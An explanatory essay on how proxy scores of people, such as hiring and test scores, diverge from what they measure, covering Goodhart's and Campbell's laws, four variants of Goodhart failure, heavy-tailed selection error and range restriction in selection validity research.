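# How automated scores of people come apart from what they are meant to measure

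## What a proxy score is and what it is meant to measure

A proxy score is a number or rank that an assessor gives a person, based on something measurable, to stand in for a quality that is hard to measure. Examination marks and credit scores are examples. Statistical models now produce many such scores, and employers, lenders, hospitals and courts act on them. A score is useful only to the extent that it matches the quality it stands in for, and it can fail to do so in several ways.

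An invented employer has 2,000 applicants for 50 jobs in customer support and wants to hire people who will do the job well. That ability is the target, the quality the assessor cares about. An application form doesn't show it directly, so the employer uses its records of past staff, which hold each person's original application and the rating a supervisor gave after the first year. A model learns which features of an application went with high ratings. The supervisor's rating is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The model then predicts a rating between 0 and 100 for each new applicant, and this prediction is the score. The rating and the score are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for the target.

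In formulas, G stands for the target and M for the proxy, and the gap between them for any one person is the discrepancy:

M = G + discrepancy

Suppose ability and scores are measured on the same scale. Ana has an ability of 60 and a score of 75, while Ben has an ability of 70 and a score of 68. The discrepancy is +15 for Ana and −2 for Ben. The employer sees only the scores, so it hires Ana, though Ben would do the work better.

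Validity is the degree to which a score reflects its target. Reliability is the degree to which the score would come out the same if someone measured the person again. A model returns the same number every time for the same form, but its scores can still be unreliable, because Ana might fill in the form differently next week and score 64. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, connected these ideas to an older distinction between "constant error", or bias, and "variable error", or unreliability. He warned that assessors tend to overlook bias when they define validity as a correlation with some criterion. A score that is ten points too high for everybody correlates with the criterion exactly as well as a correct one. He also pointed out that an eligibility score with almost no reliability amounts to a lottery. Most scores in use fall somewhere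 between that and perfect, and Campbell credited psychologists with learning to distinguish the "degrees of validity lying between total worthlessness and utter perfection".

Assessors accept discrepancies because measuring the target is expensive, slow or impossible. The employer could give all 2,000 applicants a three-month trial, but the cost would be ruinous. Waiting for the outcome is often impractical too. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* recounts how American and European regulators license some treatments on evidence from biological markers, before anyone knows how patients ultimately fare. Other targets are impossible to observe, such as how well a rejected applicant would have done. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes this limit in its formal account, in which the assessor has incomplete knowledge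 of the target G and so can act only on the proxy M.

### Three places where a score can miss

At the moment of scoring, the discrepancy has two parts. Write L for the label, here the rating that a supervisor would give the applicant after a year. Then

M − G = (L − G) + (M − L)

Suppose Ana's ability is 60, but her supervisor would rate her at 70 because she talks confidently in meetings. If the model gives her a 75, its score is 15 points above her ability. Ten of those points come from the supervisor's error and five from the model's error in predicting the supervisor's rating.

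The term L − G is the error that arises because the label is not the target. Improving the model does not remove it, because more data and a better algorithm only bring M closer to L. The error is also easy to overlook, because the usual test compares a model's predictions with labels it has not seen before, which measures only M − L. A model that predicts supervisors' ratings accurately can therefore reproduce the supervisors' prejudices. The same error affects hospital systems that predict health costs as a stand-in for health need, and it can affect any model trained on crime records. Campbell wrote that, for many crimes, a change in the recorded rate reflects a change in police activity rather than in the number of criminal acts.

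The term M − L is ordinary prediction error. It may arise because the employer has too few past employees to learn from, or because application forms contain little that bears on later ratings. A less obvious cause is that ratings exist only for people the employer hired, so the model has no direct evidence about the sort of applicant the employer always turned away. Researchers call outcomes that are recorded only for selected people "selective labels".

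Finally, people and practices change once the score is in use, and both terms can grow. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies this case in isolation. A statistician fits a model to clean past data and publishes it. Later applicants then alter their inputs, at some cost to themselves, to raise their predicted outcomes. Other things equal, they have the strongest reason to alter the inputs that carry the most weight. So a model that passes every test on historical data can still give misleading predictions for the next group of applicants.

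The people who keep the records may change their behaviour too. Campbell cites research on police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers failed to record complaints, or held them back until they had solved the case. A model later trained on those files would learn from distorted data.

### Selecting people and rewarding them

An assessor can use a score to select people without changing their behaviour, or can attach a reward to the score, such as pay or promotion, which gives people a reason to raise it. Either use can weaken the link between proxy and target, but for different reasons. Researchers call this weakening a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

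People selected for high scores are, on average, less able than their scores suggest, even when everyone is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an assessor who sets a threshold c and accepts every case in which M is at least c. A high M can come from a high G, a large positive discrepancy or some of each. The people above the threshold have therefore had, on average, more luck in their scores than the applicants as a whole, even if the errors average out to zero across all the applicants. The employer may still do much better than by drawing lots, but it will overestimate its new staff if it takes their scores at face value. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as the simplest of four variants of Goodhart's law, and as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

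Rewarding people for their scores creates a different problem, because they change their behavior to raise them. Campbell gives the example of an employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff conducted quick, ineffective interviews. When managers instead counted the people placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming". Both are examples of gaming, which means raising one's score without raising the target. Not every response to a reward is gaming, since someone who studies for a language test may well learn the language.

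The distinction affects which remedies work. Keeping the scoring rule secret makes gaming harder but doesn't reduce the luck among top scorers. A longer and more reliable test reduces the luck, but applicants will still rehearse for it if they can. The two uses often occur together, since a hiring score that applicants know about both selects among them and rewards them.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

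Discussions of this problem usually start from one of three sentences, all of them written about something other than algorithms.

The oldest published account comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls working as an economist at the Bank of England in 1970 on a study that found a fairly stable relationship in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the result as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that it could steer the money supply through interest rates alone. The limits were removed in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits, though it held up well for narrow money. Goodhart puts much of the blame for the breakdown on the policy change itself, which encouraged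 banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide.

Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a later printing of the paper, describes the experience with the new British system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In the standard wording, which Hennessy and Goodhart repeat, any "observed statistical regularity" "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. In his blunter 1997 version, a government applies the pressure and the words "tend to" are gone.

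Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the law with the example of wedding rings. Ring sales may predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is real. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would find that couples married and had children without them. The correlation depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to abandon. Steele also compares the law with Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting and finds the critique slightly more hopeful, because Lucas allowed that a forecast can survive a policy change if the model includes people's likely reaction to it.

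Campbell was writing about the evaluation of social programmes, and he presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974. The more a society uses any quantitative social indicator for its decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to damage the social processes it is meant to track. He treated the corruption of the indicator and the worsening of the work it measures as two laws. Goodhart's sentence covers only the first, in which the indicator stops being informative.

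Campbell's clearest example came from schools. He thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". Once test scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education. He added that similar biases surround course tests and entrance examinations, so his point comes close to covering the employer's ranking of applicants. He would have disliked that ranking, since he argued that evaluators should use their methods on policies and programmes and refuse to use them on individual people. He thought this was morally right, but he also admitted to the less noble reason that people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the evaluation and will try to.

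The most quoted version of Goodhart's law is also the most recent: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of auditing in British universities, restating Goodhart's idea as she found it in the work of the scholar Keith Hoskin. She was writing about examinations, and added that the more good examination performance is expected, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". She traced the practice to a 1792 proposal to mark all answers numerically, so that the best candidate could be declared "Number One". Her "target" is a level of the measure that people try to reach. This is nearly the opposite of the target G, which is the thing the measure stands for.

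Strathern's version is catchy but too broad. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* gives the example of a vaccination programme that aims to cut smallpox cases. The number of cases remains a good measure even when reducing it is the goal. Goodhart's wording concerns regularities, so it applies to indirect measures, where one thing stands in for another. A reader of the post replied that officials can only count detected or reported cases, and can lower both by looking less hard. That is a fair objection, and it applies even more to scores of people, which are almost always indirect. Goodhart's wording is also open to objection. Hand-washing goes with less disease, as the economist Noah Smith has pointed out, and it continued to do so after governments began to promote it. This is probably because hand-washing prevents disease, whereas wearing a wedding ring does not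 cause people to have children. Whether a proxy stays accurate once people try to raise it depends a good deal on whether raising it also raises the target.

### When the measure replaces the goal

People who game a score know that it differs from its target, but assessors can start treating the score as if it were the target, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term, found that incentive pay makes surrogation worse, but less so when pay depends on several measures of a strategy instead of one. Surrogation also persisted after they removed the incentive. Later work found that giving managers a measure can cause surrogation even without incentive pay.

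Campbell reports an episode in Texarkana in which private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that test. This argument defines G as M, so the two cannot differ. An employer that thinks of its applicants as "75s" and "68s" is in nearly the same position, because it has no reason to check whether the 75s are good at the job.

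### What kinds of evidence there are

Goodhart and Campbell offered little proof for their founding statements. Goodhart relied on the failure of some money equations over a few turbulent years, and Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". Researchers have needed other kinds of work to find out how often scores of people fail, and how badly. Mathematical theory can establish what must happen under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a given office or hospital. Records from systems in use allow researchers to compare scores with later outcomes, although selective labels leave some outcomes unobserved. In experiments, researchers give a scorer cases whose correct answer they already know, or randomly assign people to different kinds of assessment and observe how they behave. Natural experiments use a sudden change that nobody arranged for research,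 such as a new tool that makes a once hard-to-produce signal easy to produce. Case reports on withdrawn or disputed systems document failures in detail but cannot show how common they are. Researchers also need to compare automated scores with human assessments, because an employer that gives up its model will usually go back to interviews and supervisors' opinions, which are proxies too.

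## The four variants of Goodhart's law

A score can stop tracking its target for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix another. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law has at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A year later Manheim and Garrabrant gave each a simple model and split most of them into subtypes. Many of their examples concern wind speeds, but the models also apply to people.

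### Failures that need only selection

Regressional Goodhart is the problem of luck among top scorers, as in the example of Ana and Ben. In the model, M = G + discrepancy, where the discrepancy is random and follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose the average score on a multiple-choice test is 50, and an applicant who guesses well gets 80. If ability also follows a bell curve and half the variation in scores is luck, the best estimate of her ability is 65. This correction uses Bayes' rule, which combines her score with what the employer knows about applicants in general. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which restates the four variants, describes the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat because this correction exists. But the correction pulls every score towards the average by the same proportion, so it changes the employer's expectations without changing the ranking,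 and the lucky applicant still gets the job.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme scores arise in conditions unlike those in which the assessor observed the link between proxy and target. Suppose a firm tests a conscientiousness questionnaire on its own staff, who all score between 40 and 60. Write t for the questionnaire score, and suppose that the true relationship is

G = t − 0.02(t − 50)²

because some conscientiousness helps, but a great deal makes people slow and rigid. Between 40 and 60 the last term never exceeds two points, so the firm reasonably uses M = t. An applicant who scores 95 then gets a predicted ability of 95. Her real ability is 54.5, which is lower than the 58 of an applicant who scored 60. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency". They write the proxy as the target plus an error from simplification, which is small in the range the assessor studied and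 can be large outside it.

The relationship can also break at a particular point, which they call a change in regime:

G = M + x where M ≤ a

G = M + y where M > a

Suppose nearly everyone who scores above 80 on the questionnaire ticked the top box for every question without reading. The score is then useful up to 80 but means almost nothing above it. No amount of data from people who score below 80 would reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

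### Failures that need someone to act

In causal Goodhart, the assessor's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Suppose an employer finds that staff with a customer service certificate do better work. Keen people took the course in their own time, and their keenness also made them good at the job. The employer then pays for everyone to take it. The quality of the work stays the same, and the employer can no longer tell from the certificate who is keen. Manheim and Garrabrant call this subtype metric manipulation, because the assessor changes the metric without changing the goal. Their example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades.

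An assessor can also intervene earlier in the causal chain. If skill makes people confident and confidence earns them high interview ratings, an employer that coaches all its internal candidates to the same level of confidence will learn nothing about their skill from the ratings. The assessor may instead act on a shared cause. Manheim and Garrabrant describe pupils who take two tests, where the results correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the class in test technique, the correlation is likely to fall, though the pupils may be no worse off. These problems can arise even when the assessor understands the system perfectly, because intervening changes it.

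Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Often the assessor supplies the motive, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so led people to breed them. In their model, a reward adds the score to whatever the person already wanted:

new goal = old goal + M

The person then looks for something that affects the score but that the assessor overlooked or had never seen vary. When the firm tested its questionnaire on existing staff, nobody had rehearsed the answers, but applicants who want a job can hire a coach or lie.

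People can exploit a score even when the assessor offers them no reward. Suppose a recruitment agency earns larger fees on some candidates and knows which traits the employer's model overrates. It can multiply each candidate's fee by how much the model is likely to overrate them, and send the employer the candidates with the highest products. The employer's selection then serves the agency, even though no candidate has changed an answer. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of case the closest to Campbell's law.

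### Telling them apart in one hiring case

An employer can narrow down the cause of a failure by scoring old application forms, written before the score existed, and comparing the results with how those people later performed. Because those applicants could not have changed their behaviour in response to the score, any failure that remains is regressional or extremal. A regressional failure, caused by luck, produces a shortfall in performance that grows steadily with the score, while an extremal failure appears as a bend or break in the relationship near the top scores.

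The employer could also intervene on the proxy directly by giving the certificate course to a random half of its staff. If their work improves no more than the other half's, the certificate was only correlated with skill, and paying for the course won't improve work, which is a causal failure. If their work improves more, paying for the course makes sense, though applicants may still forge the certificate. Neither experiment detects adversarial failure, which appears only once people know about a score they have a stake in. To detect it, the employer would have to compare people who know their answers count with similar people who don't.

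All four variants can affect the same employer. Suppose the employer with 50 support jobs to fill now ranks its applicants by a score built from a test, a questionnaire and certificates. In the first year, the 50 people it hires have an average score of 90, but a careful trial shows that their average ability is 78. When they take a second version of the test and questionnaire, their average score falls to 82. That eight-point drop is due to luck on the first version, which didn't carry over to the second. The other four points of the gap come from questionnaire scores higher than any in the firm's records, in a range where higher scores don't go with greater ability.

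In the second year the employer notices that certificate holders did best, and it pays for every applicant to take the course. The model adds five points for a certificate, so every applicant now gets five more points, and the employer can no longer use the certificate to tell keen applicants from the rest. By the third year applicants are sharing sample answers online. The top scores rise by another six points, but the new staff are no better.

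A longer test would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't fix the other three problems. A cap on questionnaire scores would deal with the extremal error, and ending the free course would restore some of the certificate's meaning. New questions would make the model answers useless until the new questions leaked too. The failures also make one another worse, because rehearsed answers push more applicants into the range of scores where nobody has checked the questionnaire's accuracy.

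### Objections to the scheme

The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. Its example is a basketball team that picks players by height. The tallest player won't be the best, but a seven-foot player is still better on average than a six-foot one. Height was an imperfect measure before the team used it and is no worse now. Goodhart's wording requires a regularity to collapse and Strathern's requires a measure to stop being good, but neither has happened here. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect correlation.

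The objection is right about the wording, but it understates how harmful regressional error can be. The author treats the usual fall in correlation within a selected group as a technicality, but it matters to an employer that wants to use the same scores to decide which of its 50 new staff to promote. The argument also assumes that higher scores still go with higher ability. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the effect is very weak when discrepancies follow a bell curve. But if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the target, proxy and target correlate negatively among the top scores, so the measure does become a bad one there even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

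The post also argues that the adversarial category is too broad because it groups dishonest behavior with honest behavior. Executives who inflate reported earnings to get bonuses are corrupting information, while someone who earns slightly less to stay under a badly designed tax threshold is responding honestly to a bad rule. The same difference arises in hiring, where checking references may catch a faked qualification, but only a better scoring rule will stop applicants from collecting real but useless qualifications.

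A further complaint is that the scheme defines adversarial failure by who acts but the other kinds mostly by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the categories are separate or complete. The author later softened this complaint after concluding that no single formalism fits the whole phenomenon. Manheim replied in the comments that the 2018 paper had already called the adversarial category less clear than the others. He added that his later work treats every failure involving several agents as a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, a coached answer is a causal failure, but the applicant causes it rather than the employer.

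The distinctions between other variants are also unclear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the scheme to reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems, and treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the division into cases as interesting but not a full formalisation of the problem. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reduces the four variants to two groups. Regressional and extremal failures are problems of inference, in which the assessor draws a wrong conclusion about a world that stays the same, while causal and adversarial failures are problems of control, in which somebody changes the world.

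That division holds up best against the criticism, and it largely matches the difference between selecting people and rewarding them. John and colleagues go further and call causal and adversarial failure functionally equivalent. The distinction is still useful when scoring people, because an employer can stop paying for certificates at any time but can't stop applicants from rehearsing. The four variants work better as a checklist than as mutually exclusive categories.

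### Proxy failure as a general risk

John and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and many similar ideas describe a single process, which they call proxy failure. In this process, a "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy for that goal. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, French colonial officials who wanted fewer rats paid residents for dead ones, and later for tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

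The theory applies only when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways of raising it that are at least partly independent of the goal. A pupil, for example, can read widely, which builds knowledge that the examination may never test. She can also practise the syllabus, which raises both knowledge and marks, or memorise the examiners' favourite question formats, which raises only marks. A school that rewards marks hopes to encourage practice of the syllabus, but it also makes memorising formats more attractive, possibly at the expense of reading. John and colleagues observe that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to be the easiest. They expect such actions to be more common in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

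The theory is broader than adversarial Goodhart because it does not require agents to intend anything. Peahens that prefer long tails may cause tails to grow longer over the generations, though no peacock plans to deceive them. Similarly, an employer that keeps promoting people with high scores will fill its senior posts with people who have whatever traits produce high scores, even if nobody games the scores. The evidence for the theory is weaker than its scope suggests. John and colleagues assembled it mainly from cases that other writers had already described as failures, so it cannot show how often proxies remain accurate.

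Oliver Braganza, one of the four co-authors, told the University of Bonn in *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that pressure on a measure doesn't necessarily make it useless. Grades can all rise and still rank pupils correctly. Some proxies are tied so closely to the goal that nobody can fake them. Competition also limits the damage, since a firm that relies on badly misleading internal measures may go bankrupt. Institutions that face less competition can keep a failing measure for years. Braganza recommends combining several measures of different aspects of the goal, but warns that each one adds time and administration.

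Whether pursuing a proxy does harm also depends on the starting point. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, takes up the term proxy failure and illustrates it with two valuable features, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Suppose x is a support worker's speed and y is her courtesy. Neither can fall below zero, and her limited effort means that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

If her manager rewards only speed, she ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Her total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if she started at 3 on both, but rises slightly, from 4, if she started at 2 on both. A crude measure can therefore improve poor work, even though it can also make good work worse.

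In a reply published alongside the article by John and colleagues, Jakob Kapeller and three colleagues object that many proxies fail without any such pressure. Their examples include using public appearances to measure whether academics benefit society. Eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s, so the measure would have been misleading even if no academic had sought attention to improve a rating. John and colleagues accepted the point and now distinguish "closed" failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it a worse measure, from "open" failure, in which the proxy is poor for some other reason. A hospital that uses past costs as a stand-in for medical need can have an open failure before any doctor or patient responds to the score. Lowering the stakes would relieve a closed failure but would not help this hospital, which needs a better measure of need.

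## Theory: what is lost by selecting people on an imperfect score

When everyone answers honestly, how far an employer's top scorers fall short of their scores depends mainly on how strongly the score correlates with what it is meant to measure. If the employer is very selective, the shortfall also depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount, and this can matter more than the correlation.

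### The ordinary case

Suppose that the target G and the discrepancy are independent and both follow bell curves, so knowing an applicant's ability does not help predict the error in her score. We measure both relative to their averages among applicants, so the average target and the average score are 0. Let a be the variance of the target, which measures how widely applicants differ, and b the variance of the discrepancy. The variance of the score M is then a + b.

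Under these assumptions, the average target of people with a given score m lies on a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of G and M, which measures how far they vary together, divided by the variance of M. Because the discrepancy is unrelated to G, the covariance is just a, so

E[G | M = m] = m × a / (a + b)

where E stands for the average. The correlation between target and score is ρ = √(a / (a + b)). Dividing the target by its own standard deviation, √a, and the score by its own, √(a + b), gives a simpler formula:

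average target = ρ × score

If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, which is slightly better than the best single hiring methods achieve on average, applicants in the top 10% of scores average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only 0.88 in ability. About one in six of them is below average in ability. For the top 1%, the averages are 2.67 and 1.33. A perfect test would select a top 1% with an average ability of 2.67, so the employer gets half the possible gain, a share equal to the correlation. If the employer with 2,000 applicants hires the 50 with the highest scores, its average recruit is about as able as the applicant who ranks 240th in true ability, compared with about 1,000th if it hired at random.

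The same arithmetic produces regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. When scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the target, only a quarter of their variance comes from the target. If the errors on the two tests are independent, the top 1% will therefore fall from an average of 2.67 on the first test to 0.67 on the second, even though their ability hasn't changed. Similarly, if an employer sends its bottom 10% on a training course and retests them, their average will rise from −1.76 to −0.44 even if the course taught them nothing.

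### What happens as the cutoff rises

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, sorts proxies by what happens to the people selected as the assessor raises the cutoff on M without limit. There are four outcomes:

- no Goodhart effect, where the average target climbs towards its maximum and the score remains informative among those selected;
- benign, where the average target still climbs towards its maximum, but the correlation among those selected shrinks to zero;
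- weak, where the average target stays below some level short of its maximum, however high the cutoff;
- strong, where the average target falls towards its minimum.

The bell-curve example is a mild case, because a stricter cutoff always selects better people on average. But the stricter the cutoff, the less useful the scores are for ranking the people selected.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this remains true when ability and error are related. Write c for the covariance of the target and the discrepancy. It is positive if the score tends to overrate able people and negative if it tends to underrate them. At a high cutoff m,

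E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. With a fixed cutoff, the average target is about 0.67m if c is zero. It falls to 0.63m if c is 0.5, because part of each high score is then a bonus for being able, and rises to 0.75m if c is −0.5, when the test underrates able people. Most employers fix the number of jobs instead, which reverses the result, because errors that favour able people spread applicants out in the right order. If employers hire the top 10%, the average target is 1.55 standard deviations above the mean when c is 0.5, 1.43 when c is zero and 1.32 when c is −0.5.

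The result assumes that a is greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that condition, a score can rank people backwards. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so a higher cutoff selects worse people. The condition is unnecessary when c is zero, so the ordinary straight-line formula covers the earlier example even though b is three times a.

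### When very large errors are common

Bell curves have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. If errors follow a bell curve, those above four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than those above two. Other quantities, such as personal wealth, have heavy tails. A common heavy-tailed form is the power law, where doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same number. In one example from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, that number is less than six.

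If large errors are much more common than great ability, nearly everyone with a top score is there because of an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for errors that are independent of ability. If the errors have a heavy tail and ability has a sufficiently lighter one, the average ability of those selected returns to the average of the whole pool as the cutoff rises, so a very high cutoff does little better than choosing people at random. If the tail of the errors is light enough and ability has no upper limit, the average ability of those selected keeps rising with the cutoff.

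Before the score becomes useless, it can become misleading, with higher scores going to less able people among those selected. Suppose that ability runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 3. An applicant with an ability of 1 needs an error of at least 2 to get through, while one with an ability of 0 needs at least 3. Under the power law in the example, errors above a given threshold exceed it by an average of two-thirds of that threshold. Selected applicants with an ability of 1 therefore have an average score of 4.33, while those with an ability of 0 average 5. With bell-curve errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so the more able applicants still score slightly higher on average. Exponential errors, which lie between the two, give everyone the same average overshoot, so the correlation between score and ability among those selected is exactly zero.

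El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a negative correlation between score and target among the top scorers a strong Goodhart effect. In the later classification the same case is weak, because the average target value falls only to where it started, not to its minimum. As fewer people are selected, the average rises before it falls, so some selection still helps and the harm comes from selecting too few.

They also offer a rough rule for how selective an assessor can safely be when the errors follow a power law. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and target, the assessor should take at least about the top half, and with 0.99 at least the top 14%. Taking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. No score of people comes near that, so by this rule nearly all competitive hiring is too selective. But the rule comes from a case where the target has a fixed maximum and the errors do not.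 In another of their examples, the target also follows a power law, though with a thinner tail than the errors, and the harm begins only at around the top one in four million. If the target has the thicker tail, the score becomes an excellent guide among the highest scorers. This could happen in a sales job where a few people sell many times more than everyone else.

For selection to do worse than choosing at random, the errors usually have to depend on the target. An employer's model might have been trained on data about few weak workers, because the firm rarely hired any, and so make larger errors for weak applicants than for strong ones. Weak applicants would then get a disproportionate share of the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the largest errors go to people with the lowest targets, and the average target falls towards its minimum as the cutoff rises. Surprisingly,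 it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Doubling the cutoff divides the average target by four in one version, and by sixteen in another with a lighter tail. The assessor therefore needs to know who gets the large errors as well as how common they are.

### Fifty bad scores in ten thousand

A small scoring fault can do similar damage under ordinary statistical assumptions. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between score and ability is 0.5. The scoring software misreads the forms of 50 applicants of average ability and gives them scores with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. Leaked answers could produce the same pool, but this example involves no misconduct.

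| Selected | Share from the faulty 50 | Average target without the fault | Average target with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 5% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Top 300 | 16% | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Top 100 | 46% | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| Top 10 | nearly all | 1.68 | about 0 |

An employer with 1,000 jobs would hardly notice the fault, while one with ten jobs would hire ten people who are no better than average. The people hired are best on average when the employer takes roughly the top 300, and a stricter cutoff lowers that average.

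The usual check, the correlation between score and ability, would not reveal the problem because it falls only from 0.50 to 0.48 across all 10,000 applicants. A mixture of two bell curves does not technically have a heavy tail, but the effect is the same within the range of scores that the employer uses, because a high score is more likely to come from a large error than from great ability.

### Why a useful score can look worthless

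Employers usually check a score by comparing it with the later performance of the people they hired. This makes the score look worse than it is, because everyone they hired had a high score and the remaining differences are small. Psychologists call this range restriction. If u is the standard deviation of scores among those selected, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, the correlation left among those selected is

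ρu / √(1 + ρ²(u² − 1))

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, give the example of a firm that hires the top half of its applicants, which reduces u to 0.60. A correlation of 0.5 then drops to 0.33, or to 0.23 if the firm hires only the top 10%. The employer that took 50 people out of 2,000 would expect a correlation of about 0.19. Even if the true correlation were zero, a sample of 50 would produce one at least that far from zero nearly one time in five. The employer could therefore easily abandon the test, even though it had provided half the benefit of a perfect one.

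The most direct remedy is to admit some people regardless of their scores. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent to pilot training a group of enlistees, 42% of whom would normally have been excluded for low scores, according to an account from SIOP, a professional society for occupational psychologists. Those with higher scores were more likely to complete the training and less likely to have accidents. Few employers will hire people they expect to fail, so researchers generally use the formula in reverse to estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants.

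Researchers have long disputed this correction. For decades the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues argue that this figure and many others are too high. The large corrections came from studies that tested applicants and followed them up, but about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had mostly hired them on some other basis, such as an interview. If the correlation between the interview and the test is 0.5 and the firm hires 30% of applicants, u is still 0.90, so the correction should be small. In one European review, 78% of the studies covered existing employees, yet corrections for range restriction and unreliable measures of performance raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

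Even institutions that use a test to select people seldom use it alone. Across 174 American colleges, applicants' scores on the SAT admissions test varied 1.2 times as much as those of enrolled students. Given the colleges' offer rates, the expected ratio would have been 1.54 if they had selected on the SAT alone.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare the old and new estimates:

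| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The correlations vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, the middle 80% of correlations run from 0.18 to 0.66. These correlations are also with measured job performance, often a supervisor's rating. Correcting for random error in the ratings doesn't remove the supervisor's prejudices, so the correlation with actual performance could be lower.

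The revised figure for cognitive tests relies on old studies. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and reports a correlation of 0.22 after correction. For the employer hiring 50 people out of 2,000, the average recruit would be 1.19 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation is 0.51, 0.72 if it is 0.31, and 0.51 if it is 0.22.

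Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking misleading because it compares estimates corrected for range restriction with uncorrected ones, and abilities, such as general intelligence, with methods, such as interviews, which can measure many different abilities. One of the critics, Jesús Salgado, was the lead author of the European review. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these complaints are unrelated to their principle of leaving an estimate uncorrected when the data for a sound correction are missing. An earlier reply to three of the same critics, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, supports correction wherever researchers have the data.

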